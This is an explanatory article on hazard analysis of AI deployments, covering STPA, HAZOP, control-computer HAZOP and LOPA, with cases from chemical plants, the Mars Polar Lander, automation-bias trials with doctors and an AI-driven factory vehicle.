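# Hazard analysis of AI deployments: software, documentation and operators

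## What a hazard analysis of an AI deployment examines

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which a team works out how a system could cause harm, under what conditions, and what would prevent it. Engineers in the chemical and aerospace industries have done this for decades, and researchers and companies have applied such methods to AI deployments since about 2020. An AI deployment is an AI system in use at a particular place, including its software, its documentation (written material that describes the system or gives instructions to people or models) and its operators, who run the system, supervise it or act on its output. A language model that doctors at one hospital consult about diagnoses is a different deployment from the same model answering students' questions at home, because the operators, documents and possible harms differ.

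The methods share most of their vocabulary and differ mainly in what teams look for. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) teams look for deviations from how a system is meant to work, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) teams for unsafe commands, and FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) teams for ordinary variations that can combine to cause harm.

### Loss, hazard, cause and safeguard

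A loss is an outcome that the people concerned want to prevent. Examples from the STPA handbook, reproduced by the open-source software foundation Eclipse, range from death and injury to a failed mission and dissatisfied customers. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment.

When a car follows ten metres behind a lorry on a motorway, the potential loss is a collision, and the hazard is that the gap is shorter than the car's stopping distance. The hazard leads to a collision only if the lorry also brakes hard. The causes of the hazard might be a driver who misjudges distances, a message on her phone, or rain that has lengthened the stopping distance. Safeguards can act at different points. Keeping a two-second gap prevents the hazard, automatic emergency braking may keep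 it from becoming a collision, and a seat belt limits the injury.

Defining a hazard as a state rather than an accident is practical because the driver controls the gap but not the lorry. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), a chapter that brings this tradition to AI, notes that the definition limits attention to states the system should never be in, which gives designers more room to remove them.

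*Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) describes the traditional process. Engineers define the conditions in which the system will operate, divide them into scenarios, look for hazards in each scenario, and then rate the likelihood and severity of each harm.

### What a test score leaves out

Developers test a model's accuracy by running it on cases with known answers and counting how often it is right. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that all benchmark results of this kind, including those for "fairness", "safety" and "alignment", measure properties of a component, while safety emerges from the whole arrangement in which the component works.

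A model's error rate helps analysts estimate how often a wrong output will occur, but it doesn't show who will see that output, whether that person can tell that it is wrong, or what happens next. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) therefore treats model performance as one feedback signal among several, along with data quality, logs of how people interact with the system, and users' perceptions.

Classical assurance of critical software requires a near-complete understanding of how the critical components behave. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that this is considered infeasible for AI, and proposes reducing how much the rest of the system relies on the model. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adds that many of the techniques that build confidence in ordinary software, such as formal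 verification, do not carry over to machine-learning models. If nobody can show that the model will always be right, much of the safety has to come from the system around it.

### Two accounts of accidents

In the older account, an accident is the end of a chain of failures. For example, a valve sticks, an alarm fails to sound, an operator misses a reading, and a tank overflows. The remedy is to break the chain with more reliable parts or backups.

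The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued for decades that this misses a large class of accidents. Her standard example in *Engineering a Safer World* is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as expected. The software interpreted the signals as touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines. The lander crashed even though no part had failed. The designers had overlooked how the legs and the engine software would interact.

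Leveson's alternative treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, human or machine, needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the effects, and a model of the thing it controls. Accidents often happen when that model no longer matches reality. For example, a driver following a lorry may brake too late because she thinks the gap is large enough, even though her brakes work perfectly. Dobbe lists the forms such an error can take: the controller gives an unsafe command, omits a necessary one, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late.

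The second account has a further advantage for AI. Leveson defines failure relative to requirements, so nothing can fail where nobody has specified or assumed a requirement. No one has a complete specification of what a language model should answer. When a model gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis, analysts may be unable to say clearly whether the component "failed", but they can say whether a patient was about to receive the wrong treatment.

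Leveson concludes from cases like the lander that "Safety is a system property, not a component property", a sentence quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014). Dobbe applies this to AI with the example of predictive policing, where a model forecasts crime. Even if developers adjust the model until its outputs pass a fairness test, officers with biased habits who use it will still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, and those arrests become training data for the next model. An analyst who examines only the model will miss this feedback loop, so the analysis has to include the police force and the source of the data.

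Dobbe also applies the control account to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly because of automated risk classification. The system influenced decisions using illegitimate inputs. It did not represent how an accusation affects a household, and it had no safeguard against false accusations. He argues that the hazard would have emerged naturally if the model of the process had included the families' finances and health. He may be right, but he wrote after the scandal, when he knew what to look for, and explaining cases in hindsight cannot establish that a team would have found the same hazard beforehand.

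A wider boundary also means more to analyse, and it is not obvious where to stop. Dobbe himself calls it naive to expect these strategies to transfer straightforwardly to AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow went further and held that accidents are inevitable in systems with tightly linked parts and unplanned interactions, whatever engineers do. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Engineers can also remove a hazard altogether or loosen the links between parts. They can also add some safeguards without predicting every possible accident, such as lifeboats on a ship.

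According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, audits of whole systems and of the organisations that run them are still not common in AI.

### What documentation does

Documentation has four roles in a hazard analysis, and a single document can have several of them.

Analysts read the documentation to learn about a deployment, so gaps in it matter. Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, asked people who build and manage machine-learning models for financial firms to draw the steps of their work. The combined map runs from experiments through deployment to monitoring, and it centres on technical components. An analyst with only that map would learn how a firm monitors its model but almost nothing about what an employee does with a customer's score. Publishing the documentation does not solve this problem. *When Openness Fails* (2025)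 criticises schemes that treat openness as a fixed property, such as whether documentation is publicly accessible, and leave out how much expertise a reader needs or whether users have a way to report errors.

Documentation is also part of the system under analysis wherever people or models follow it. The clearest AI example is a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a user's first message. If someone at the hospital adds a line telling the model to name only the most likely diagnosis, the doctors no longer see the alternatives, even though nobody has changed the model. Analysts can therefore examine each line of a system prompt as they would a valve or a piece of code.

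A hazard analysis also examines documents that serve as safeguards, such as warnings and emergency procedures. When a safeguard is a written warning, the analyst should ask what happens if people ignore it. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S in "Autopilot" mode drove into a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla had issued guidance and warnings about using the feature, but, as Dobbe recounts, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design permitted long periods of driver disengagement and uses inconsistent with that guidance. It also found that the system was not designed to recognise a lorry crossing the car's path. The software was thus working within its design, and the safeguard for situations it could not handle was largely the driver's attention, which the design did too little to ensure.

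Finally, the analysis produces a record, often a hazard log, which lists each hazard with its causes, safeguards, ratings and owner. For the Dutch benefits system, one entry might have listed the hazard that an official treats a family as fraudulent because of a risk score alone. Its safeguards might have been that, before any payment stops, a person checks the evidence and the family can appeal. Engineers turn such entries into requirements. The STPA handbook also advises teams to write down their assumptions and any losses they have deliberately excluded, so that later readers can tell an exclusion from an oversight.

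### What operators contribute, and what can go wrong

Documents describe work as imagined, which usually differs somewhat from work as done. Dobbe, using older terms, contrasts the "normative procedures" of designers with the "effective procedures" that operators develop under time pressure and economic incentives, or because experience has taught them something the designer did not know. After an accident, investigators can label any such departure an error, so a finding of "operator error" is easy to reach but explains little.

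Departing from procedure can prevent an accident as well as cause one. *Engineering a Safer World* notes many cases in which operators prevented an accident by ignoring the prescribed procedure, and others, such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, in which following their training contributed to one. In 1972, the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew out in flight, and part of the cabin floor collapsed and severed the control cables that ran along it. According to Thomas in *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop*, the pilot, Bryce McCormick, had earlier decided on his own to train himself to fly with only the engines. He landed the plane without any deaths. An analysis of the written procedures would not have found this safeguard, because it depended on one pilot's initiative, and the next crew might not have had it.

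Designers can make recovery depend less on luck. Leveson recommends giving operators more than one path to a safe state, enough time and feedback to act in small steps, and a way to see their own errors while they can still reverse them. For a doctor using an AI adviser, that could mean seeing the evidence behind a diagnosis before ordering treatment.

The best-measured weakness of operators in AI deployments is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms familiar from aviation and monitoring work: people overlook problems the automation does not flag, and they follow its wrong advice. It also cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

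*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025, that measured the effect of wrong advice on 44 doctors. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received error-free recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice; the adjusted difference was 14 percentage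 points (the preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

If the three altered cases accounted for the whole effect, the drop in those cases would be about 28 points. No group worked without AI, so the difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and we can't tell from the trial whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have done alone. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and the patients were fictitious.

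Other studies give very different estimates of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found it "in its purest form" in about 7% of pathologists' assessments, while AI advice improved performance overall. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own work. But the doctors in Pakistan were experts doing a familiar kind of task, so expertise does not eliminate the bias. An analyst should probably not apply a single rate from this literature to a new deployment.

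The information shown alongside a model's advice can change the result. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a confidence rating with a traffic light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). An accuracy test of ChatGPT-5.1 would not have revealed this difference, since both groups received the same advice. However, the traffic light can show green beside a wrong diagnosis if the three other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT-5.1.

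## How chemical plants analyse procedures, operators and control computers

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry, where plants relied on written instructions and human operators long before they had computers. According to *HAZOP*, a set of lecture slides (Rausand, 2005), the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) laid the basis for the method in 1963. Its engineers started from "critical examination", a technique for questioning what each part of a task achieves, how else it could be done, and whether it is necessary. ICI and an industry association published the first guide in 1977. Engineers have since extended the method to written procedures, to software and, with adapted guide words, to AI.

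HAZOP is qualitative. A team uses it to find what could go wrong, and uses other methods, such as LOPA (layer of protection analysis), to calculate how often it might happen.

### An example with a cooling-water pipe

The team first divides the plant into nodes, which are parts small enough to discuss one at a time, such as a pipe, a pump or a vessel. It writes down the intention of each node, which is what the node should do in normal operation. Then it combines a guide word with a parameter such as flow, temperature or pressure to get a deviation. The standard guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". For example, the team combines "reverse" with "flow" and asks what would happen if liquid ran backwards through the pipe.

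Suppose the node is a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor, a vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. The intention is for 200 litres of water a minute to flow through the pipe during the reaction. Combining "no" with "flow" gives the deviation "no flow". Rausand's list of causes for this deviation includes a blockage, a burst pipe and a section that somebody isolated by mistake. The team might consider a maintenance worker who closed a valve to repair a pump and forgot to reopen it. The consequence is that the reactor overheats and its pressure rises.

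The team then lists the safeguards already in place. Suppose the reactor has a high-temperature alarm and a relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. The alarm sounds only once the reactor is hot, and the relief valve protects the vessel by releasing its contents, which may harm people nearby. The team might therefore recommend a flow meter that shuts off the supply of reactants as soon as the cooling water stops. The secretary records this action on a worksheet with the name of the person who must carry it out, and the team moves on to "less flow".

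This is slow work. Seven guide words and three parameters give 21 combinations for one pipe, although the team can skip the ones that make no sense. The team also has to consider the pipe in each mode of operation, including start-up, routine shutdown and emergency shutdown. *Operating Procedures*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), warns that many hazards can arise when a plant starts up or shuts down. For instance, a dryer may overshoot its normal temperature before the controls settle, and a furnace may explode if the fuel ignites late.

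Recorded actions protect people only if someone carries them out. Two years before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, an audit noted unsafe practices and safety devices that did not work, but nobody fixed them (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014, *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*). Rausand recommends that the whole HAZOP team meet again later to check which actions are complete.

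### Studying a written procedure

A procedural HAZOP follows the same routine, except that its nodes are the steps of a procedure. A 1996 explosion at a British dye factory shows how much can depend on one step. According to *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction*, a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, workers fed nitrosylsulfuric acid by hand into a reactor containing an amine and sulfuric acid. The feed took about five hours, and the batch was supposed to stay between 30 and 40 °C. The process had run for many years without a problem.

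On the day of the explosion, the batch overheated to almost 50 °C. The workers stopped the feed, cooled the batch to 25 °C and started feeding again. By the time they finished, the cooling system could no longer control the temperature. A cold batch can be dangerous even though it looks safer than a hot one, because reactions slow down as they cool, so the added chemical can build up unreacted and later release its heat all at once.

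Imagine that the procedure for a process like this had five steps, with "reagent" standing for the chemical that the operator feeds in:

1. Load the reactor with the starting mixture and switch on the stirrer.
2. Warm the batch to between 30 and 40 °C.
3. Add the reagent over five hours.
4. If the temperature leaves the range, stop adding reagent.
5. When all the reagent is in, take a sample for the laboratory.

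For each deviation, the team asks how bad wording in the procedure could lead an operator to make it, and how an operator could make it even if the procedure were correct.

| Guide word | Deviation | Flaw in the text | Departure by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step omitted | Nobody switches on the stirrer | The text does not mention the stirrer | A phone call interrupts the operator after loading |
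| Too much | Too much reagent goes in | The text gives litres, but the gauge shows kilograms | The operator misreads the gauge |
| Too early | Reagent goes in while the batch is cold | The text gives no minimum temperature | The operator wants to finish before the shift ends |
| Out of order | The stirrer starts after the reagent is in | The text lists the stirrer after the feed | The operator notices the silent stirrer an hour late and switches it on |
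| Wrong item | A different chemical goes in | The text uses a name that appears on two kinds of drum | The operator picks up the wrong drum |

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An editor can correct litres to kilograms, but a tired operator could still misread a gauge however the procedure is worded. A measuring tank that holds only enough reagent for one batch might prevent that mistake. The plant could also fit an interlock, a device that keeps the feed valve shut unless the stirrer is turning, which would deal with both versions of the stirrer problem. HSE lists restarting a batch reactor after its stirrer has failed as a possible cause of an uncontrollable reaction.

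The five steps also contain a flaw that is easy to miss. Step 4 specifies when to stop adding reagent but not when to start again. An operator who cools the batch to 25 °C and resumes has followed the procedure. If the step read "resume only between 30 and 40 °C", the same action would depart from the procedure, and the team would ask why someone might do it. The batch might be behind schedule, or nobody may have explained that cold can be dangerous.

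Rausand gives a set of guide words, adapted from B. Kirwan's work, that suits this kind of question better than the standard set. "Unclear", "step in wrong place" and "incorrect information" direct the team to the text. "Step unsuccessful" directs it to the demands on the operator, and "interference effects from others" directs it to colleagues doing other jobs nearby.

### How often procedures are the problem

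HSE's *Revitalising procedures* cites a study of refinery incidents in the United States in which procedures were the most common root cause among human factors and accounted for 22% of all incidents. HSE does not name the study, so readers can't check how the investigators assigned causes. The figure may also combine different problems, since HSE describes companies that rely too heavily on procedures, workers who don't follow them, and procedures that are inadequate. Better wording would mainly help with the last of these. The 22% figure is a good reason to study procedures, but we can't infer from it how many of those incidents a procedural HAZOP would have prevented.

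Interviews give a better idea of why workers depart from written procedures. Sasangohar, Peres and colleagues (2017) interviewed 72 workers at nine sites, including refineries, chemical plants and an offshore drilling vessel, for *Investigating written procedures in process safety*. Workers neglected procedures that were out of date or overloaded with information, and they consulted procedures less as they learned a task by heart. Most said they used them partly out of concern for their jobs or fear of punishment. At some sites managers supplied the list of possible interviewees, which could have favoured contented workers. The researchers kept the interviews anonymous and cite the critical comments they heard as evidence against a strong bias.

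If workers follow procedures partly out of fear, they have a reason not to tell an analyst when they deviate, and may simply say "yes" when asked whether they follow the procedure. HSE suggests asking workers how they do a particular task, whether they always do it that way, and how they remember it. It also recommends looking at "black books", the personal notebooks in which experienced operators keep useful information. These can reveal a safety step that everyone performs but the written procedure omits, or a dangerous shortcut that has become routine.

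Even an accurate procedure can be a weak safeguard. A safety note in the archive of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) discusses a furnace start-up in which failing to open a vent valve could have serious consequences. According to the note, a checklist would probably not have helped, because operators performed the start-up so often that they knew it by heart and would not have used the list. The suggested remedies included interlocked valves and a warning light showing the vent valve's position.

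HSE's *Control systems* gives a typical failure probability of one in ten, and one in a hundred at best, for an action that a safety case expects an operator to take. These are general planning figures, and an operator with a clear alarm and plenty of time may do better than one with neither. But a HAZOP team that writes "operator follows procedure" in the safeguards column should not treat it as equal to a well-maintained automatic shutdown. HSE accepts reliance on a procedure for a major hazard only if the company has first made all reasonable attempts to remove or reduce the hazard and can provide assurance that people will comply.

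### The team and its documents

Guide words only prompt people to think, so a HAZOP depends on what the team knows. Rausand's basic team for a process plant consists of a project engineer, a commissioning manager, a process engineer, an instrument or electrical engineer and a safety engineer, along with a leader and a secretary. The leader should have no responsibility for the process, because one of the pitfalls Rausand lists is a team member defending "my design" or "my procedure" instead of examining it.

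Rausand treats the operating team leader and the maintenance engineer as additions to this team, depending on the process. Making them optional may be reasonable for a plant that has not been built. But when the team is analysing a procedure in daily use, leaving them out saves little effort and loses a lot of information, because operators know which steps are awkward and which ones their colleagues skip. HSE advises companies to get input on procedures from as many users as possible, including people from different shifts.

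Before the first meeting, the team also collects operating instructions, start-up and emergency procedures, data on the chemicals, and piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show how the pipes, valves and instruments connect. These documents must match the current plant. If workers added a bypass around a valve last year and nobody updated the diagram, the team will conclude that closing the valve stops the flow, when in fact the liquid would run through the bypass. The worksheet will look complete despite this error.

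Documentation often falls out of date. *Computers in Chemical Plant*, a paper written around 1990 by Jones, an HSE specialist, lists outdated diagrams and specifications among its concerns about computer-controlled plants. Jones remarked that many of these concerns had persisted despite published guidance. Accurate information can also be hard to use. After one major incident, HSE found that critical instructions were scattered across several documents with incorrect cross-references between them. HSE recommends that companies walk through a procedure in the plant before issuing it, which takes little effort and can catch both problems.

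### Kletz's reactor and the control-computer HAZOP

When computers took over part of the operators' work, HAZOP teams also had to understand the instructions that programmers turn into software. A control-computer HAZOP, or CHAZOP, applies the method to the signals a computer receives, the commands it sends and the rules that connect them. *Computer Control and Human Error*, a book on accidents at computer-controlled plants, surveys several versions that engineers and researchers have proposed.

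Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at ICI, described an accident in the early 1980s that shows why such a study is necessary. A computer at a reactor in England controlled the flow of catalyst, which speeds up the reaction, and the flow of cooling water to a condenser that removed the heat. As Brazendale and Lloyd retell the story in *The Design and Validation of Software Used in Control Systems*, the programmers had been told that if anything went wrong on the plant, the software should leave all the control variables as they were and sound an alarm.

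One day, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had just begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. (Brazendale and Lloyd have "reactant" instead of "catalyst".) The software sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate. The operators went to check the oil. According to an account in the IChemE archive, they found that the oil level was normal and the signal false, but by then the reactor had overheated. The relief valve opened and the contents of the reactor escaped into the air.

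Leveson and Stephanopoulos treat this case, like that of the Mars Polar Lander, as an accident in which no component failed. That isn't quite right if the oil signal was false, since something in the sensor or its wiring must have been faulty. But the hazard did not depend on that fault. A correct signal about a real oil shortage would also have made the computer hold the cooling water flow fixed, so a better sensor would have prevented this accident without removing the hazard.

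The instruction to freeze the controls is sensible while a process is steady, because valve settings that were right a minute ago are probably still right, but it is dangerous just after someone adds catalyst, when the reactor needs more cooling every minute. Similarly, the right emergency shutdown for a batch process depends on the state the process has reached (Margetts, 1987). The instruction was also ambiguous, and Kletz found that the programmers had been unsure what it meant. "Keep the variables as they are" could mean keeping the water flow constant or keeping the reactor's temperature constant, which would have required more water.

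The same oil signal also weakened two safeguards at once, by stopping the computer from adjusting the cooling and drawing the operators' attention away from the reactor. This was a common-cause failure, so a worksheet that listed "computer controls temperature" and "operators watch temperature" as separate safeguards would have overstated the protection.

A team had carried out a HAZOP during the reactor's design. Kletz found that the people concerned did not understand what went on inside the computer. "Less flow" in the cooling-water pipe is an ordinary HAZOP deviation, and any chemical engineer could have named its consequence, but the team apparently did not know that an oil alarm could reduce the flow.

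A CHAZOP team would take the alarm instruction as the node. "No" gives the deviation that the computer makes no change to the cooling water when the reaction needs one. For "other than", the team would consider an alarm about something unrelated to the reactor, such as a gearbox. For "late", they would ask how long the controls may stay frozen while the operators investigate. Each guide word leads the team to ask what each control might be doing when an alarm arrives. Good guide words are easy to choose after the accident. To answer the question beforehand, the team would have needed to bring together in one meeting a programmer who knew that the freeze included the cooling water and a chemist who knew what happens after the catalyst goes in.

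Leveson and Stephanopoulos go further and criticise HAZOP itself. They argue that it treats accidents as chains of failures, and that methods built on this view cannot find causes the analysts do not already know. The reactor case supports this only in part. Somebody knew what the software would do on an alarm, but the study failed to bring that knowledge to the people examining the cooling system. A different method might have made these people talk to each other, but so might inviting different people to the study.

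Testing the software would not have helped much. Brazendale and Lloyd distinguish verification, which checks that each stage of development meets the requirements set by the previous one, from validation, which checks that the result is what the plant needs. The reactor's software followed its instruction, at least on one reading, so it could have passed verification. Brazendale and Lloyd add that even a mathematical proof that software meets its specification will not reveal a situation that nobody foresaw.

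HSE's checklist for control software includes a question about whether the specification sets out different requirements for start-up, normal operation and shutdown. This is close to the problem with the reactor, but adding catalyst is part of normal operation, so a reviewer could have answered "yes" and still missed the hazard.

### Other accidents with control computers

Kletz's reactor accident is a single, memorable case, so it could give a misleading picture of what usually goes wrong. Jones classified an early group of incident reports that HSE had collected on computerised control systems. The largest category, at over 30%, was poor "safety integrity", for example a lack of back-up or safety devices. Poor maintenance accounted for over 15%. Poor specifications, including unrecognised hazards, and poorly controlled modifications each accounted for over 10%, and poor operation for over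 5%.

Kletz's reactor probably belongs with the poor specifications, so it is typical of a substantial minority of cases. Over 60% of the causes arose before the systems went into use. Jones, an experienced inspector, thought that a step-by-step hazard assessment would probably have identified many of these, but this was his judgement rather than the result of a trial. He gave only lower bounds for each category, so small differences between them mean little.

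Broomfield (1997), in *The Integration of Hazard Evaluation Procedures and Requirements Engineering*, tried to build such evidence into a method. He analysed more than 300 computer-related incidents and used the patterns to decide which questions an analyst should ask. The analyst first identifies the parts of the system that matter for safety and works backwards from each hazard to find what the software must do to prevent it. The analyst then draws the relevant tasks on a timeline and examines them with questions based on HAZOP and on failure modes and effects analysis, which considers how each part could fail. The timeline would have been useful for Kletz's reactor, where the danger came from two events close together. Broomfield tried the method on a printing machine and a water treatment plant and reported that it was effective, but acknowledged that his set of questions had not been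 proved complete.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that losses from interactions between parts that all work as designed are becoming more common and more important, although many losses still come from failed parts.

Jones was already worried about the programs of his day that imitated human experts. He listed ways they could go wrong, including incorrect knowledge, misunderstanding by the user, and reasoning that broke down in unexpected situations. He noted that an engineer could at least follow the logic of conventional control software in principle. A HAZOP team could have read the alarm instruction in Kletz's reactor and argued about what it meant. A machine-learning model contains no such instruction to read, so the team has to concentrate on what goes in, what comes out and what people do with it.

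### US rules and management of change

US law requires much of this practice. The regulation 29 CFR 1910.119, enforced by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, applies to sites that hold more than specified quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. Before analysing hazards, employers must compile written safety information about the chemicals, technology and equipment, including piping and instrumentation diagrams and safe limits for variables such as temperature and pressure. They may then use any of several methods, including HAZOP. The team must include at least one employee with experience of the particular process and one person who knows the method. The employer must update the analysis at least every five years.

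The analysis must also address "human factors", but the regulation does not specify how. An employer might run a procedural HAZOP with operators from every shift or fill in a short checklist.

The rules on operating procedures are more specific. Employers must write clear steps for each phase of operation, including the first start-up, temporary operations, emergency shutdown and restarting after one. The procedures must state the operating limits, what happens if the process goes outside them, and how to correct or avoid this. The five-step batch procedure above would not meet this requirement, since it gives a temperature range but doesn't mention the danger of a cold batch or how to recover from one.

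Employers must also certify every year that their procedures are current and accurate, but certification does not guarantee that they are. Sasangohar and colleagues describe an earlier study of four refineries in the United States and Canada, published in 2000, eight years after the US regulation took effect. Workers there often did not trust their procedures because they were out of date or incorrect. The sites had a great many procedures, and keeping them up to date was expensive.

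The regulation's management-of-change rules are meant to keep the documents consistent with the plant. Before an employer changes the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, it must consider the technical basis for the change, the effect on safety and health, any revisions to the operating procedures, how long the change will last and who has to authorise it. It must also inform and train workers whose jobs the change affects before the process restarts. The employer can skip the review for a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump that meets the same specification as the old one.

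It is often hard to recognise that something counts as a change. A programmer who rewrites the alarm instruction for a reactor changes how the reactor behaves without altering any pipework. The regulation's list of changes does not explicitly include software, and it omits staffing. If a night shift goes from three operators to two, the written procedures stay the same, but nobody may be free to watch the temperature while a colleague checks the oil. HSE's guidance is broader and lists a significant change of personnel as a reason to revise a procedure.

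Changes can also come from outside the plant. Jones described a service in which suppliers diagnosed and adjusted a plant's computers remotely, sometimes from another country. He advised companies to use it with the utmost caution, because someone outside the company could amend the code or alter an operating sequence. A plant's managers cannot review a change they don't know about. A hospital that uses a language model over the internet has the same difficulty when the supplier updates the model.

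## A factory vehicle analysed with HAZOP, failure modes, fault trees and LOPA

A machine-learning model can become less reliable even if nobody updates it. For example, a vehicle that has learned to recognise cardboard boxes may start missing obstacles when the factory switches to clear plastic crates. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) used HAZOP, failure mode analysis, fault trees and LOPA to look for hazards of this kind in a self-driving factory vehicle.

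The vehicle is a small flatbed that collects raw materials, delivers them to machines and takes the finished parts to the next station. It has no wires or magnetic tracks to follow. An AI model makes all the steering and speed decisions using cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The vehicle has to avoid people, pallets and other vehicles on a shop floor that changes constantly.

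Chambers works for HSE, which funded the study, but he says the study does not necessarily reflect HSE policy. He calls the worksheets "conceptual", so the numbers in them are best read as examples rather than measurements. He also describes the case study as practical evidence for the adapted methods. That seems too strong, because he does not compare the hazards on the worksheets with real accidents or with a second team's findings.

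### Guide words for machine learning

According to Chambers, engineers designed HAZOP and similar methods for systems that behave predictably, and the methods miss some risks that are specific to AI. He keeps the HAZOP routine but adds guide words for typical weaknesses of machine learning. Three rows from his worksheet, slightly shortened, show how the guide words work.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible causes | Existing safeguards | Recommendations |
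|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The vehicle treats a reflective floor as open space | Glare; a sensor that has lost its calibration | Remote override; emergency stop buttons | Check sensor data in real time; test in more environments |
| Overconfidence | The vehicle attempts a risky manoeuvre around an obstacle | Nobody has properly checked the model's confidence scores | Human supervision; limits on where the vehicle may go | Take uncertainty into account when planning a path |
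| Drift | The vehicle moves more erratically over time | Changes in the factory; ageing equipment | Periodic software updates; performance monitoring | Detect drift in real time; use adaptive controls |

The first row is the closest to an ordinary HAZOP deviation. Sunlight on a wet floor confuses the sensors, the vehicle drives on, and it may hit a wall or a person. Both safeguards need somebody to notice the problem and react. If the vehicle is three metres from the wall and travelling at one metre a second, that person has three seconds to do both.

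"Overconfidence" means that a model's confidence scores are higher than its accuracy justifies. When the model assigns 99% confidence to the judgement that there is room to pass, it should be right about 99 times in 100. If it is right only 80 times, the vehicle will attempt gaps it should avoid.

The plastic crates are a case of "drift", and the remedies for drift can create new hazards. A software update that helps the vehicle recognise crates might make it worse at recognising people, so it needs a management-of-change review, just as a new valve would. Adaptive controls that keep learning while the vehicle works are even harder to review. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains that safety engineers would have to show that every possible change in such a system's behaviour is safe, and that this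 is probably infeasible in most cases.

Chambers's other two guide words are "bias amplification" and "generalisation failure". In bias amplification, the vehicle is worse at detecting certain objects, such as dark ones, which would be a serious problem in a factory where everyone wears navy overalls. In generalisation failure, the vehicle responds badly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles.

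These guide words, such as "overconfidence", already name a fault, whereas a team can combine traditional ones like "more" and "late" with a parameter and find a fault nobody expected. For example, combining "less" with "model confidence" gives a vehicle that brakes for shadows. This can be dangerous because a worker who has to restart the vehicle thirty times a shift may stop checking why it stopped. Combining "late" with "object detection" gives a vehicle that recognises a person correctly but too late to stop. Neither deviation is among the five that Chambers presents, so a team should probably use his guide words in addition to the traditional ones.

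The choice of guide words also affects the conclusions. Chambers reports that most of the AI-related hazards came from problems with data and algorithms. But he was unlikely to find anything else, because he used guide words such as "drift" and "bias amplification" and left hardware faults out of the study. That excludes, for example, a vehicle that detects a person correctly but hits her because its brakes are worn.

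### Guide words from other researchers

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) keeps more of the original list. It applies HAZOP to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find a dock, at three levels: the whole vehicle, the process of developing the model, and the inside of the model.

At the first level, Qi and colleagues combine "no" with "action" to describe a case where the camera briefly sends no data, the vehicle does nothing, and the current pushes it off course. The remedies include a second guidance system that uses sound, and keeping a safe distance whenever the vehicle is uncertain. At the second level, the nodes include collecting and labelling the training pictures. For the two lower levels, they add guide words such as "wrong", "incomplete", "incapable" (nobody can label part of the data) and "perturbed"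 (an attacker has altered the data). "Wrong label", for example, means that somebody has mislabelled pictures, which makes the model less accurate. At the third level, the team looks for unsuitable settings in the model's layers.

The second level is the most useful addition for the factory vehicle. Suppose a contractor labelled pictures of crouching workers as pallets. A team that examined only the finished vehicle might find that it sometimes misses people, but would struggle to find out why. The third level needs specialists and a lot of time, and Qi and colleagues allow teams to skip it if they can deal with all the hazards at the higher levels. They also acknowledge that choosing guide words is subjective. Their method links causes across levels by matching guide words, so two teams that describe the same cause differently could miss the link.

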